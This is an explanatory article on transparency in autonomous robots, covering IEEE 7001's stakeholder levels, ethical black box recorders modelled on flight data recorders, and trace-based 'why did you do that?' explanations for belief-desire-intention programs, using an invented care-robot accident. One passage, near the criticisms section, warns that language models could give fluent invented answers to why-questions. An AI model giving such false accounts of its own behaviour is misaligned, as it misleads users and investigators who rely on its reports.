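# Transparency for users, certifiers and accident investigators: robots that explain themselves and "ethical black box" recorders

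## Why users, certifiers and investigators need different information

In robotics and artificial intelligence, transparency means giving a particular group of people honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form they can use. People demand it of autonomous systems, such as care robots, driverless cars and medical diagnosis software, which make their own decisions in response to some input. It is one of the most popular principles in ethical guidelines for AI, and *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of guidelines call for it. But each set defines the word differently, and usually vaguely.

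*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman, lives alone with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. One afternoon she climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips, and cannot get up. No alarm goes out. A neighbour finds her some time later, and a paramedic notices the robot moving between the kitchen and the living area with no evident purpose. Rose recovers, and her family wants to know what happened. The paper argues that the family today would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for an answer, and that the manufacturer might not have the means to find one.

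### What each of them needs to know about the care robot

Rose needs information she can understand without training. Before anything goes wrong, she needs to know things like whether the robot can hear her from the next room and whether it still detects a fall when the wireless network drops. Soon after the fall, she needs a sentence or two, such as "I lost contact with the sensors in your flat, so I did not detect your fall." This explanation leaves out almost all the detail, but it has to be true because she will use it to decide whether to keep relying on the robot.

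Rose needs information she can understand as much as she needs it to be true. The robot in the scenario announced its fault by asking aloud for help with its lost connection, but Rose most likely did not understand the problem, though a maintenance engineer would have.

The agency that approved the robot did its work long before the fall. Its staff needed evidence that the manufacturer had built the robot to its specification (verification) and that a robot built to that specification suited the job (validation), which here was looking after a frail person who lives alone. At the least, certifiers want the technical specification and documents showing how the manufacturer checked both. For a closer look, they may want the source code, the materials to repeat the tests and, if the system learns, details of where its training data came from. How closely they look depends on how much harm a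 fault could do, and Winfield and colleagues contrast a car's autopilot with a program that recommends music. Every alarm in Rose's flat depended on a single wireless hub, a weakness that a certifier with the design documents could have spotted before anyone fell.

An investigator arrives after the accident and has to reconstruct what the robot's sensors registered, what its program decided, what its motors did, and when. A record of the last few seconds may not be enough, since a fault that matters in the afternoon may have begun the previous evening. The people involved can supply only part of this information. Rose remembers nothing after the slip, the neighbour does not recall seeing the robot, and the cleaner who was there earlier thinks it was in the living room but is not sure. The manufacturer knows the most about the machine, but it also has the most to lose from the findings. The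 investigator therefore needs a record detailed enough to test rival explanations and secure enough that nobody has to rely on the manufacturer's account.

### Transparency and explainability in IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, built these differences into its transparency standard, IEEE 7001. The draft, P7001, defined transparency as a transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder". The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder".

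Designers count as a source, so transparency can come from a manual or test report as well as from the robot itself. The honesty condition rules out deceptive statements as well as false ones. The last condition requires a recipient, so anyone who calls a system transparent must say to whom. An earlier British set of robot principles used the word more narrowly, to mean that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent" so that vulnerable users do not take it for more than a manufactured object.

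The same draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's "internal state and decision-making processes" are accessible to non-experts, which makes it a part of transparency. A robot that keeps an excellent data log but cannot answer its owner's questions is largely transparent to investigators but has very little explainability.

A stakeholder group consists of people who need the same kind of information. The drafters recognised users, certification agencies, accident investigators, the wider public, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The public should at least be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, while lawyers and expert witnesses draw on what the other groups receive. The drafters graded transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each group. According to Setchi et al. (2020), the Royal Society had taken a similar view of explanations, in that developers may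 want technical detail about how a system processes data but end users seldom do.

Publishing a robot's complete log would not make the robot transparent to everyone. If Rose's family received the log, they would have an accurate file of timestamps, joint positions and signal strengths, but would be no closer to knowing why nobody came. Under the IEEE definition, this is not transparency for them, because the information is not in a form that is meaningful to them. Disclosure can also cause harm. A full log from a child's toy robot could expose the child's private life, and details of how a system works can help someone attack it.

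The short answer, "I lost contact with the sensors", gives an investigator no times or readings, and no way to rule out damaged sensors or a microphone with too short a range. It also comes from the machine under investigation. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues want robots to give accounts of their own actions, but warn against taking those accounts at face value. The group that drafted P7001 argued over the same point, since some information is useless without interpretation but an interpretation generated by the system can introduce errors.

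How inaccurate an explanation is depends partly on how the robot makes decisions. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that any human-friendly explanation from a sufficiently complex system must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". They had in mind programs that weigh up to a million features of their input, where a readable explanation names only the few most important. The claim is too strong for robots in general. Stulp, Bauer and colleagues, in *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics*, describe a robot that works from an explicit plan, written in symbols that a program can translate into words. Such a robot can report a step of its plan briefly and accurately, though an investigator would still want to see the plan itself.

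### The flight data recorder

The investigator's record is modelled on the flight data recorder, a crash-protected device that continuously stores measurements of an aircraft's movements, controls and systems. It is one of the two "black boxes" on an airliner; the other records sound in the cockpit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, gives the specifications in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. The data recorder keeps 25 hours of flight data and must withstand an impact of 3,400 g, half an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet.

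American regulators first tried to require recorders in the 1940s, after a series of airline crashes. They withdrew one rule in 1944 and another in 1948 because nobody could supply a suitable device. They succeeded with a third rule in 1957, which gave airlines until 1 July 1958 to fit crash-protected recorders to airliners that weighed more than 12,500 pounds and flew above 25,000 feet (Grossi, *Aviation Recorder Overview*, 2006). These recorders scratched traces of altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time onto metal foil. The foil typically moved six inches an hour, so the record of a whole accident might take up a tenth of an inch, and investigators read it through a microscope.

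Newly built airliners in the United States must record at least 88 parameters, such as airspeed and the position of a control surface. Some recorders can track more than 1,000 others.

Much of that growth came from investigations that had lacked enough data. In March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. Its recorder held five parameters: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the moments at which the crew used the radio microphone. It did not record how the control surfaces had moved, and the investigators' 1992 report gave no probable cause. After another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, the NTSB complained that neither plane's recorder had supplied the information it needed. The Federal Aviation Administration had declined for decades to require better recorders, citing cost. In 1997 it issued a rule that made airlines record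 the pilots' control inputs and the resulting positions of the control surfaces.

Recording more parameters does not help if the recorder loses power. Both recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before it crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. American and Canadian investigators then asked for a backup power supply that would keep the voice recorder running for ten minutes.

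This history is one reason roboticists who admire the flight recorder credit investigation as well as the device for aviation's safety. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915, more than forty years before recorders became compulsory. Its successors ask what happened, why it happened, and what to change to prevent it happening again. Winfield and colleagues stress that the purpose is to learn. Aviation rules allow evidence from a major accident investigation to be used only to improve safety, not in disciplinary proceedings or lawsuits, which makes it easier for people to speak openly. How much investigation and recorders contributed to aviation's safety record is a matter of judgement, because engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

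The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, which killed 260 people, shows that a record of events may not explain them. A preliminary report a month later established that the fuel control switches of both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after take-off. It also described one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denying that he had. It did not establish why the switches moved. Investigators have since found nothing abnormal in the switches' locking mechanism, as IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported in July, and went on to examine the thrust control module. They have also carried out a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind. In November 2026, seventeen months after the crash, the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the inquiry was in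 its final phase, according to Reuters' *L'enquête sur le crash d'Air India qui a fait 260 morts* (2026).

### The why-button and the ethical black box

*How to design trustworthy robot butlers*, published in The Conversation in May 2016, described a household robot that tells its owner what it is doing when asked. The mechanism would be deep in the robot's code, so that it "has to tell it like it is". In February 2017, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. If a care robot does something unexpected, its user should be able to ask "why did you just do that?" and get an intelligible reply.

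The German Aerospace Center later turned the idea into a contest among its own robotics teams. In the Green Button Challenge, teams had to add a green button to robots that already had a red one for stopping them. When someone presses the green button once, the robot states what it is doing, and at the second press it states why. The humanoid Rollin' Justin won in January 2020. While turning a solar panel in a mock-up of a Martian solar farm, it could explain that it was aligning the panel to clean it. Stulp and colleagues report that if someone kept pressing the button, the robot replied, "I don't know. Nobody told me". This was accurate, since a person had set the goal and the robot had no record of the reason.

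Winfield's February article also called for a law against operating autonomous systems without something like a flight data recorder. In July 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who studies human-centred computing at Oxford, named this device in *The case for an ethical black box*. They proposed that all robots and autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor data and the relevant parts of their internal state. Without such a record, they argued, investigators will struggle to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, nobody can then properly assign responsibility, and the public is unlikely to trust the machines. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield wrote that investigating robot accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) is "more or less impossible" without the recorder.

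The argument assumes that there will be accidents to investigate, but the statistics are thin. A search of US workplace accident records back to 1984 found 43 that mentioned robots, 29 of them fatal, but those were industrial accidents. For robots that live among people, Winfield and colleagues had little evidence beyond crashes of partly automated cars and a news report of a shopping-mall security robot that bruised a child's leg. Their forecast that such accidents will be more common rests on reasoning: these robots work close to untrained and sometimes vulnerable people, in homes that aren't arranged for robots. That reasoning seems sound, and reports are scarce partly because no one collects them. "More or less impossible" overstates the difficulty a little, because witnesses and physical evidence can establish a good deal. In Rose's case they would explain the fall but not reveal that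 the robot had been losing its connection on and off for a day. The prediction about public trust is harder to assess, and a recorder might lower trust in a robot that deserves little.

An ethical black box is a data logger. It doesn't explain a robot's decisions or judge whether the robot behaved well, but the name has caused some confusion. The headline of Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”* continues "That Explains Their Decision-Making", and a reader could easily suppose that the box judges the robot too. Winfield and colleagues explain the word "ethical" in a footnote: "Because it would be unethical not to have one." The Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* gives the same reason. A robot may well contain a separate program that checks its actions against ethical rules, and Charisi and colleagues wanted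 the recorder to store that program's internal states too, but the investigator would still have to judge them.

The two proposals can share data, since a robot that logs its decisions and the reasons for them can use that log to answer its owner's questions. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, list this among the benefits of a recorder, but note that a robot consulting its own black box would break their rule that data should flow only from the robot into the recorder. The rule is meant to ensure that the recorder can never affect what the robot does.

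## The transparency levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 gives each of five stakeholder groups its own transparency scale, which runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). The why-button is a level on the scale for users, and the data recorder is a level on the scale for accident investigators. A manufacturer can use the scales to grade an existing robot or to decide what to build into a new one.

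Transparency is harder to measure than energy consumption because there is no instrument for it. According to Winfield and colleagues, the drafters solved this by looking at what people can do with the information they have. An investigator may be able to discover nothing about the minutes before an accident or may be able to build a detailed timeline, and there are recognisable steps in between. Each level names a feature that takes a system up one step, such as a time-stamped log. The assessor decides, yes or no, whether the system demonstrably has that feature.

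The drafters wanted the levels to stretch designers beyond the existing practice of 2021. Level 1 requires features that a well-designed system already has or could easily add. The higher levels require progressively more, including some features that researchers were still working out. The drafters allowed for likely advances in explaining machine learning but left out distant prospects such as artificial general intelligence.

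### The levels for users and investigators

The 2021 paper gives a shortened version of two of the scales, as the draft defined them for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
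| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in speech or text | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
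| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A manual might have warned Rose that her care robot's alarm depended on the wireless network, if she had read that far. At level 3, she could have asked the robot why it did nothing, but only after the event. Level 4 would probably have helped most, because she could have asked "what would you do if I fell down?" and learned about this dependence in advance. To answer either question truthfully, the robot needs some record or model of its own decision-making.

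An investigator with a level 1 recording might have watched Rose climb onto the chair and the robot drive past her. The level 2 log would have shown when the robot lost contact with its sensors. Level 3 would have added the robot's decision to keep moving between the rooms, and level 4 the reason for that decision. Level 5 requires the designers to give investigators software that makes a long log readable, but it adds no data.

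Levels 1 and 2 for investigators posed no great technical difficulty in 2021. Level 3 was harder because robots in general had no logging standard to follow, although cars did. Winfield and Studley (2023) note in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that a draft open standard for the ethical black box has since appeared. Level 4 requires access to the inner workings of the control program, which a robot's programming interface does not normally expose.

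The investigators' levels are cumulative because each adds to the same body of evidence, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not cumulative, because a manual, a simulation and a why-function are separate products that can replace one another. A designer may supply the simulation instead of the written manual, or both. A user score therefore has to list every level the robot meets, since a robot with "level 3 for users" can explain what it just did but might come with no manual.

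According to IEEE (2022), its board approved the finished standard on 8 December 2021, and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022. It is free to download. The published version keeps the five groups and the graded levels, but seems to add a level 5 for users, which the draft lacked. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group, "from minimally acceptable to stringent". The full definitions also have to fit software such as chatbots and credit-scoring programs, so anyone grading a real system needs the published text rather than the shortened table. IEEE's statement of scope covers systems that learn and their training data, but excludes transparency between machines.

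### The levels for the public, certifiers and lawyers

For the public, level 1 follows a proposal called the Turing Red Flag law. People should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since a robot's cameras may well capture passers-by.

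The certifiers' scale starts with the specification and test documents. Level 3 adds a high-level simulation model of the robot, and higher levels may extend to the source code.

The scale for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concerns the manufacturer. Level 1 requires the manufacturer to hold a quality management certificate, such as ISO 9001. Level 2 requires an ethical risk assessment, which is a structured search for ways the product could harm people, including psychologically or through loss of privacy. Level 3 requires ethical governance processes, and level 4 requires complete audit trails for all of these.

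### Grading a toy bear and specifying a hospital cleaner

The standard can be used to grade an existing system, in a System Transparency Assessment, or to set the levels a new system should reach, in a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each procedure with an invented product.

| Stakeholder group | Toy bear (levels found) | Hospital cleaning robot (levels required) |
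|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Public | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

The bear, RoboTED, connects to the internet over Wi-Fi. Its eyes are cameras that let it recognise faces, a chatbot in the cloud produces its replies, and motors let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared for them, and that hackers might gain access to it. The assessment also recommended adding a data log, and the transparency grades are based on the assumption that the manufacturer added one.

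Parents get a manual that explains the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust, and shows them how to guard against hacking and check that personal data has been deleted (level 1). An interactive online guide for parents and children meets level 2. The bear announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes, which is level 1 for the public. Certifiers can see that the bear meets the European safety standard for electric toys, and can read a description of the system and how the manufacturer validated it (level 2). Investigators have the new log and lawyers can obtain the ethical risk assessment, both of which are level 2.

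An assessment records what a system has, so the paper does not explain why the bear should stop at these levels. Some of the gaps look serious for a toy with these risks. The bear can hold a conversation but cannot explain its own behaviour, although Winfield and colleagues point out that some explanations might reveal personal information about the child. The bear also need not warn visitors that its eyes are cameras, because it only reaches level 1 for the public.

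The manufacturer of the cleaning robot does have to justify the transparency levels it chooses. nextVac, an established maker of household vacuum robots, wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes for the elderly. Its designers visit such places and talk to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, then write the transparency specification before they design anything. Next, they write an initial product specification and carry out an ethical risk assessment of it. They repeat the process until they have a design that is feasible, suits the customers and deals with the risks.

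The specification requires a manual on use and maintenance (level 1) and an interactive guide for operators and facilities managers (level 2). It leaves out the why and what-if functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which it can signal with lights and sounds. Those signals also show the public what the robot is doing, and its design makes clear that it is a machine (level 1). At level 2, physical cues show where its sensors are, and published information explains what data it stores and why.

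nextVac gives certifiers a simulation as well as the safety certificate and validation documents (level 3). Investigators get a log that includes high-level decisions (level 3) but no personal data. The company considers it not essential to log the reasons for decisions or provide tools for viewing the log, since the robot does little and does not learn. It offers lawyers everything up to the audit trails (level 4), and it already had much of this material.

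Winfield and colleagues see value in making a company explain why it does not need the higher levels. Other people can then dispute the explanation. They could point out, for example, that a robot with few behaviours can still stop in a corridor and block a trolley, and that a log without reasons might not show why it stopped. The specification is also hard to reconcile with the cumulative rule, because level 3 for investigators includes the level 1 recording of the robot's surroundings, and it would be difficult to make a useful recording of a hospital ward without capturing personal data.

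### Criticisms of the levels

A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Most robots would already comply, since they typically come with a user manual. Winfield and colleagues accept that this minimum may be adequate for some harmless uses, but they consider it misleading to say only that a product "is compliant with P7001". A manufacturer should report the result for every group. That would inform anyone who reads the full assessment, but a customer who sees only the word "compliant" on the box could still be misled.

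The full set of results is also hard to summarise. Level 3 means a why-function for users, a simulation for certifiers and a standard log with decisions for investigators, and these are not necessarily equal in difficulty or value. The groups are treated as independent, and a system that scores 4 for one is not expected to score 4 for another. An average or total would therefore mean very little, and a buyer cannot rank two robots unless one is at least as good for every group.

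An ethical risk assessment, not the scales, determines how much transparency a product needs. The recommended method is the one in the British standard BS 8611, which researchers have used on real machines. McGinn, Scott and colleagues, in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, combined it with another tool, the ethics canvas. But Winfield, in *RoboTed a case study in ethical risk assessment*, calls the process subjective and warns that it may not expose every risk, since it depends on how well a team can imagine what might go wrong. Two careful teams could therefore agree on a robot's grades but disagree about whether they were good enough. This seems unavoidable, because the answer depends on who could get hurt and how badly, but it limits what "objectively assessed" can mean.

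Some levels also required techniques that were immature in 2021. Winfield and colleagues name the why and what-if functions for users, and the higher levels of testing for systems that learn. Rollin' Justin and its green button had shown that a why function was possible, but that robot was a contest entry, not a product. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing a learning system is useful, especially if it scores badly, because the score reveals the gap in transparency.

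*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) uses a different scale, from 0 to 5. A system at level 2 recognises when its behaviour needs explaining and offers an explanation unprompted. At level 3 it can also tailor the explanation to different audiences. The review found no working system above level 2 and only one conceptual approach that reached level 4.

Language models have made it more likely that a robot will appear to reach level 3 without doing so, because a manufacturer can add one that gives a fluent answer to almost any why-question. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, so invented answers ought to fail. But to catch them, an assessor has to test whether the answers are true, which is much more work than checking that the robot can give them.

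The list of questions is also short. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) calls the IEEE levels "fairly limited" on explainability. It adds "why not?" and contrastive questions, which ask why a system did one thing and not another. Rose's family, for example, would surely want to ask why the robot kept moving between rooms instead of calling for help. The scoresheet also covers questions about what a person would need to change to get a different result. In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis program, users can ask "why?" and "what if?" but not what they would need to change. The scoresheet has no equivalent of the IEEE requirements on warning bystanders or informing certifiers, and the paper presents it as a complement to the standard.

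A robot can have all the right transparency features and still confuse its users. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) suggests that lay people may understand transparency differently from the researchers who build it in, and proposes a scale to measure how transparent a robot's behaviour seems to them. Such ratings would usefully supplement the yes-or-no test but could not replace it, because a robot may seem clear while giving a false account of itself. The standard's drafters also worried that explanations can make people over-confident in a system.

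### Uses and revisions since 2022

Winfield and colleagues said the standard would have succeeded if people applied it to real systems and if it led to more specific standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles. There is little sign of either. In December 2025 IEEE listed no active projects for the working group, and in January 2026 the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI still had no use cases. Companies may be using the standard privately, but documented uses are few and come mainly from research.

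The most detailed example is an experiment in a mock hardware shop in Germany. Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, had 146 people buy a drill and a bottle of mould remover from a robot and open a customer account. They used IEEE 7001 to design a version of the robot that was transparent to users and bystanders. This version told customers facts about the drills without being asked, gave the source of those facts, offered to explain how the shop would use personal data, and said "I will open my hand now" before releasing the bottle. Signs around the shop gave further explanations.

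All 21 people who met the transparent robot opened an account, compared with 77% of the 22 who met a neutral version. They were also more relaxed, particularly about giving personal details, though the interaction took longer (5 minutes 20 seconds on average, against 3 minutes 30 seconds). The groups were small, and the transparent robot also gestured more and asked for people's names more sympathetically, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference. A hidden operator chose what both robots said, so the experiment suggests how people might respond to a robot built along these lines, but not whether a robot could meet the standard by itself. Opening an account also does not show that customers understood what would happen to their data.

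An earlier paper by the same team, *Stores are Liable for Their Robots!?* (Busch, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2023), notes that it is unclear whether the data recorder the standard requires would meet the law's requirements for deciding who is liable after an accident. A manufacturer could therefore reach a high transparency level for investigators with a log that does not settle a claim for damages.

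ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sets out the kinds of information that different stakeholders may need about an AI system. Such a taxonomy can help a company decide what to disclose, whereas the IEEE 7001 levels grade what the company has provided.

Nobody has to use the standard, which helps explain its slow uptake. Winfield and Studley point out that all standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them. In Britain, a care robot in a hospital or care home arguably falls under the workplace safety regulator. The same robot in a private home has no regulator, so in a flat like Rose's the manufacturer would decide the level of transparency.

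## Answering "why did you do that?" from a record of a robot's reasoning

To reach level 3 for users in IEEE 7001, a robot has to explain its previous action in speech or text. It can do this truthfully if its control program keeps a trace, a time-ordered record of its reasoning steps, and another program looks up the answer in it. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built such a prototype by adapting tools that help programmers find mistakes in their code (*The "Why did you do that?" Button*, 2020).

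Programmers usually look for a mistake by pausing a program and running it forwards from there. A why-question works backwards from an action to its causes. Ko and Myers built a tool called the Whyline, which answered programmers' "why did" and "why didn't" questions about what a program had produced. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, reports that the Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight in one evaluation, and adapts the idea to programs like those that control some robots.

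### Programs with beliefs, goals and plans

The method needs a program that has explicit reasons for its choices. Koeman and colleagues used a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, in which a belief is a statement the program treats as true. For example, at(5,5) means the robot is at position (5,5). Beliefs can be wrong or incomplete. A goal is something the program should bring about, such as holding(rubble).

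A plan specifies how the program responds to a new goal or belief. It has a trigger, a condition called a guard, and a list of steps. For example, a plan could have the new goal holding(rubble) as its trigger, the belief at(5,5) as its guard, and the action lift_rubble as its only step. A step can also add another goal, which then triggers its own plan.

An intention is a task in progress. It holds the steps still to be done and the events that led to them. A robot can have several intentions at once. The program picks one intention, finds the plans whose triggers and guards fit, and selects a plan, by default the first in the programmer's list. It carries out the next step, reads the sensors, creates new intentions to add or remove beliefs, and starts again.

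*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which neural networks do narrow jobs such as recognising objects, while a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program decides where to go and what to do. The BDI program receives all the robot's data, so it has everything an explanation might need. Its explicit plans also make it possible to verify its decisions mathematically. Stulp and colleagues favour a similar division, in which a robot may learn to recognise a spoon with a neural network but should store its knowledge of what a spoon is for in symbols.

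### What the trace contains

The prototype works with a BDI language called Gwendolen. Its trace records each time the program creates, selects or changes an intention, finds that a guard is true, selects a plan or performs an action. It also lists the plans available at each choice. New beliefs and goals appear as new intentions or as changes to existing ones, and every intention has an ID number.

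Saving the program's whole state at every step would slow the robot down. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* found that a record of the changes is enough to reconstruct the state at any moment, and Koeman and colleagues took their recording method from that paper.

The trace is far too long to serve as an answer. Koeman and colleagues print a sample in near-English, and its seven entries cover little more than adopting the goal of holding some rubble.

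### How the why function searches the trace

The function why(event, trace) returns an explanation of an event. For each kind of event, it has a rule that specifies what to look for earlier in the trace.

| To explain | The function looks for |
|---|---|
| An action | The selection of a plan that includes the action |
| The selection of a plan | The guard that was true, and the new goal or belief that triggered the plan |
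| A belief | The creation of an intention to add the belief, or its presence at start-up |
| A goal | The plan or start-up instruction that added the goal |
| The creation of an intention | Start-up, something the robot perceived, or an earlier plan |

The function searches backwards and takes the latest event that fits. When it explains an action, it considers only events that belong to the same intention. Otherwise, if the robot were lifting rubble for two different tasks, the function could find the wrong plan.

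It could apply the rules again to each event it finds, all the way back to the start of the program, but for end users it stops by default at the reason the program selected a plan or created an intention. Users can click on part of the answer to ask about that part.

### A worked example

Suppose a rescue robot at position (5,5) has just lifted some rubble. This invented trace leaves out routine entries, such as switches between intentions.

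| Step | Intention | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Program starts, with an instruction to adopt the goal holding(rubble) |
| 2 | 1 | Program adds the goal holding(rubble) |
| 3 | 2 | Sensors report a position, so program creates an intention to add the belief at(5,5) |
| 4 | 3 | Program creates an intention to respond to the new belief at(5,5) |
| 5 | 1 | Program finds that the guard at(5,5) is true for the lifting plan |
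| 6 | 1 | Program selects the lifting plan |
| 7 | 1 | Program performs the action lift_rubble |

The user asks why the robot lifted the rubble. The function starts at step 7, searches back through intention 1 for the latest selection of a plan that includes lift_rubble, and finds it at step 6. It then looks up the reasons for selecting that plan and finds the guard, at(5,5), at step 5 and the trigger, the new goal holding(rubble), at step 2. It skips steps 3 and 4 because they belong to other intentions.

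The explanation is still a string of logical terms. For each application, someone has to write a dictionary that pairs every term with a phrase. It might turn at(X,Y) into "I was at position (X,Y)", and the function fills in the numbers. The program has its own translations for symbols of the programming language, such as "added the goal" for "+!". Joining the phrases with "because" and "and" gives an answer such as "I lifted the rubble because I had selected a plan that included lifting it. I selected that plan because I believed I was at position (5,5) and had the goal of holding the rubble."

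The function stops there because it has reached the reason for selecting the plan. The user then clicks on the belief to ask why the robot thought it was at (5,5). The function searches back from step 5 for an intention to add that belief. Step 4 mentions the belief but is a response to it, so it does not fit. Step 3 is an intention to add the belief, and it came from the sensors, so the answer is "I believed I was at position (5,5) because I perceived it."

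The trace stops there because it does not cover how the sensors and their software arrived at the position. If they got it wrong, the answer would still accurately explain why the program acted, but the user would have to check the position some other way. An explanation of the goal would also stop, at step 1, because someone gave the robot that goal at the start.

### Where an answer should stop

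Almost any action depends on a long series of earlier choices, any of which could answer "why?" Winikoff's 2017 paper defines an explanation as an earlier point where the program could have chosen differently and would then not have performed the action. It recommends giving the closest such point first and letting the person ask again, which it compares to answering a small child. The why-button's default stopping point follows the same principle.

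There is some evidence that people like answers of about this length. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from universities to rate explanations of surprising actions by a kitchen robot, such as going to open the dishwasher when the user had asked it to clear cups from the table. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.9 for those that listed the robot's beliefs at length and 1.6 for those that gave only the overall goal. The participants only read about the robot, but the gap between 4.4 and 1.6 is very large. It suggests that the why-button's answers are more useful because they include the guard as well as the goal.

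Pressing the green button on the robot Rollin' Justin gives the user the purpose of an action, whereas Koeman and colleagues' function also reports the belief that made the plan applicable. Justin's planner stores what each action requires and achieves. A program works backwards from the goal, linking each requirement to the latest earlier action that fulfils it. When someone asks why Justin is turning a solar panel, the robot follows these links forwards. It turns the panel to align it, so that it can wipe the panel clean. If an action has several effects, Justin mentions only the first one listed, which its designers assume is the main one.

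### Tests of the why-button

Koeman and colleagues describe their system as a prototype and did not evaluate it formally. They developed it on the tutorial programs that come with Gwendolen, one of which produced the rubble explanation. They also tried it on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft on inspections of oil rigs and wind farms. The program selects the aircraft's route between the legs of a rig based on wind speed, wind direction and how much risk is acceptable.

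The program's developers, who had helped write the dictionary, looked at sample explanations and said they would be useful to the intended users, experts in unmanned aircraft and offshore inspection. But none of those users tried the system. The developers' approval is weak evidence, because people who wrote the route-selection rules can easily follow a terse reference to them. The presentation also needed more work, because the explanations listed the values of variables separately instead of putting them into the sentence.

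Koeman and colleagues also recorded a trace from a small wheeled robot running a BDI program in Python. The recording worked without further changes, but the plans appeared as raw code because nobody had written translations for them. A manufacturer would therefore have to budget for writing and testing these translations, because a single wrong one could make an explanation false even when the lookup was correct.

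### Questions about what the robot did not do

Users of the prototype can ask for the reasons behind an action, a belief or a goal. Koeman and colleagues left why-not questions for later work. This is a serious gap for people like Rose's family, who want to know why the robot didn't call for help.

If the robot never called for help, the trace has no entry for the call, so the function has no entry to start from. It would have to find the plans that include a call for help and work out why none of them led to one. Perhaps the trigger never occurred, a guard was false, the program selected another plan, or an earlier step failed. Winikoff had already defined and implemented why-not questions in 2017, but for programmers. Luckcuck and colleagues suspect that explanations from such debugging tools may not suit people who aren't programmers.

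Luckcuck and colleagues' own proposal deals with questions about what a robot cannot do, though they had not yet built the system. For example, an inspector might ask a rover in a nuclear waste store, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The explanation program gives the BDI program the instruction as a dry run, without moving the rover. The instruction fails because the waypoint is too close to a storage drum, and the rover reports this. An ethical black box could not do this by itself because it only receives data. Certifiers could also use dry runs to test safety rules before the rover went anywhere.

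Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* starts from the possibility that the user's account of what happened differs from the program's. The user and the program each reveal their account a little at a time until they reach the point where the accounts diverge.

Many why-questions are contrastive ("why this and not that?"). *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the alternative named in the question to shorten the answer. In the paper's example, a program can get coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, from a colleague's office, or from a shop. It starts by fetching its own card. A full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including the colleague's absence and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If the question is "why your own card and not someone else's?", only two parts remain: the program had its own card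 and preferred to use it.

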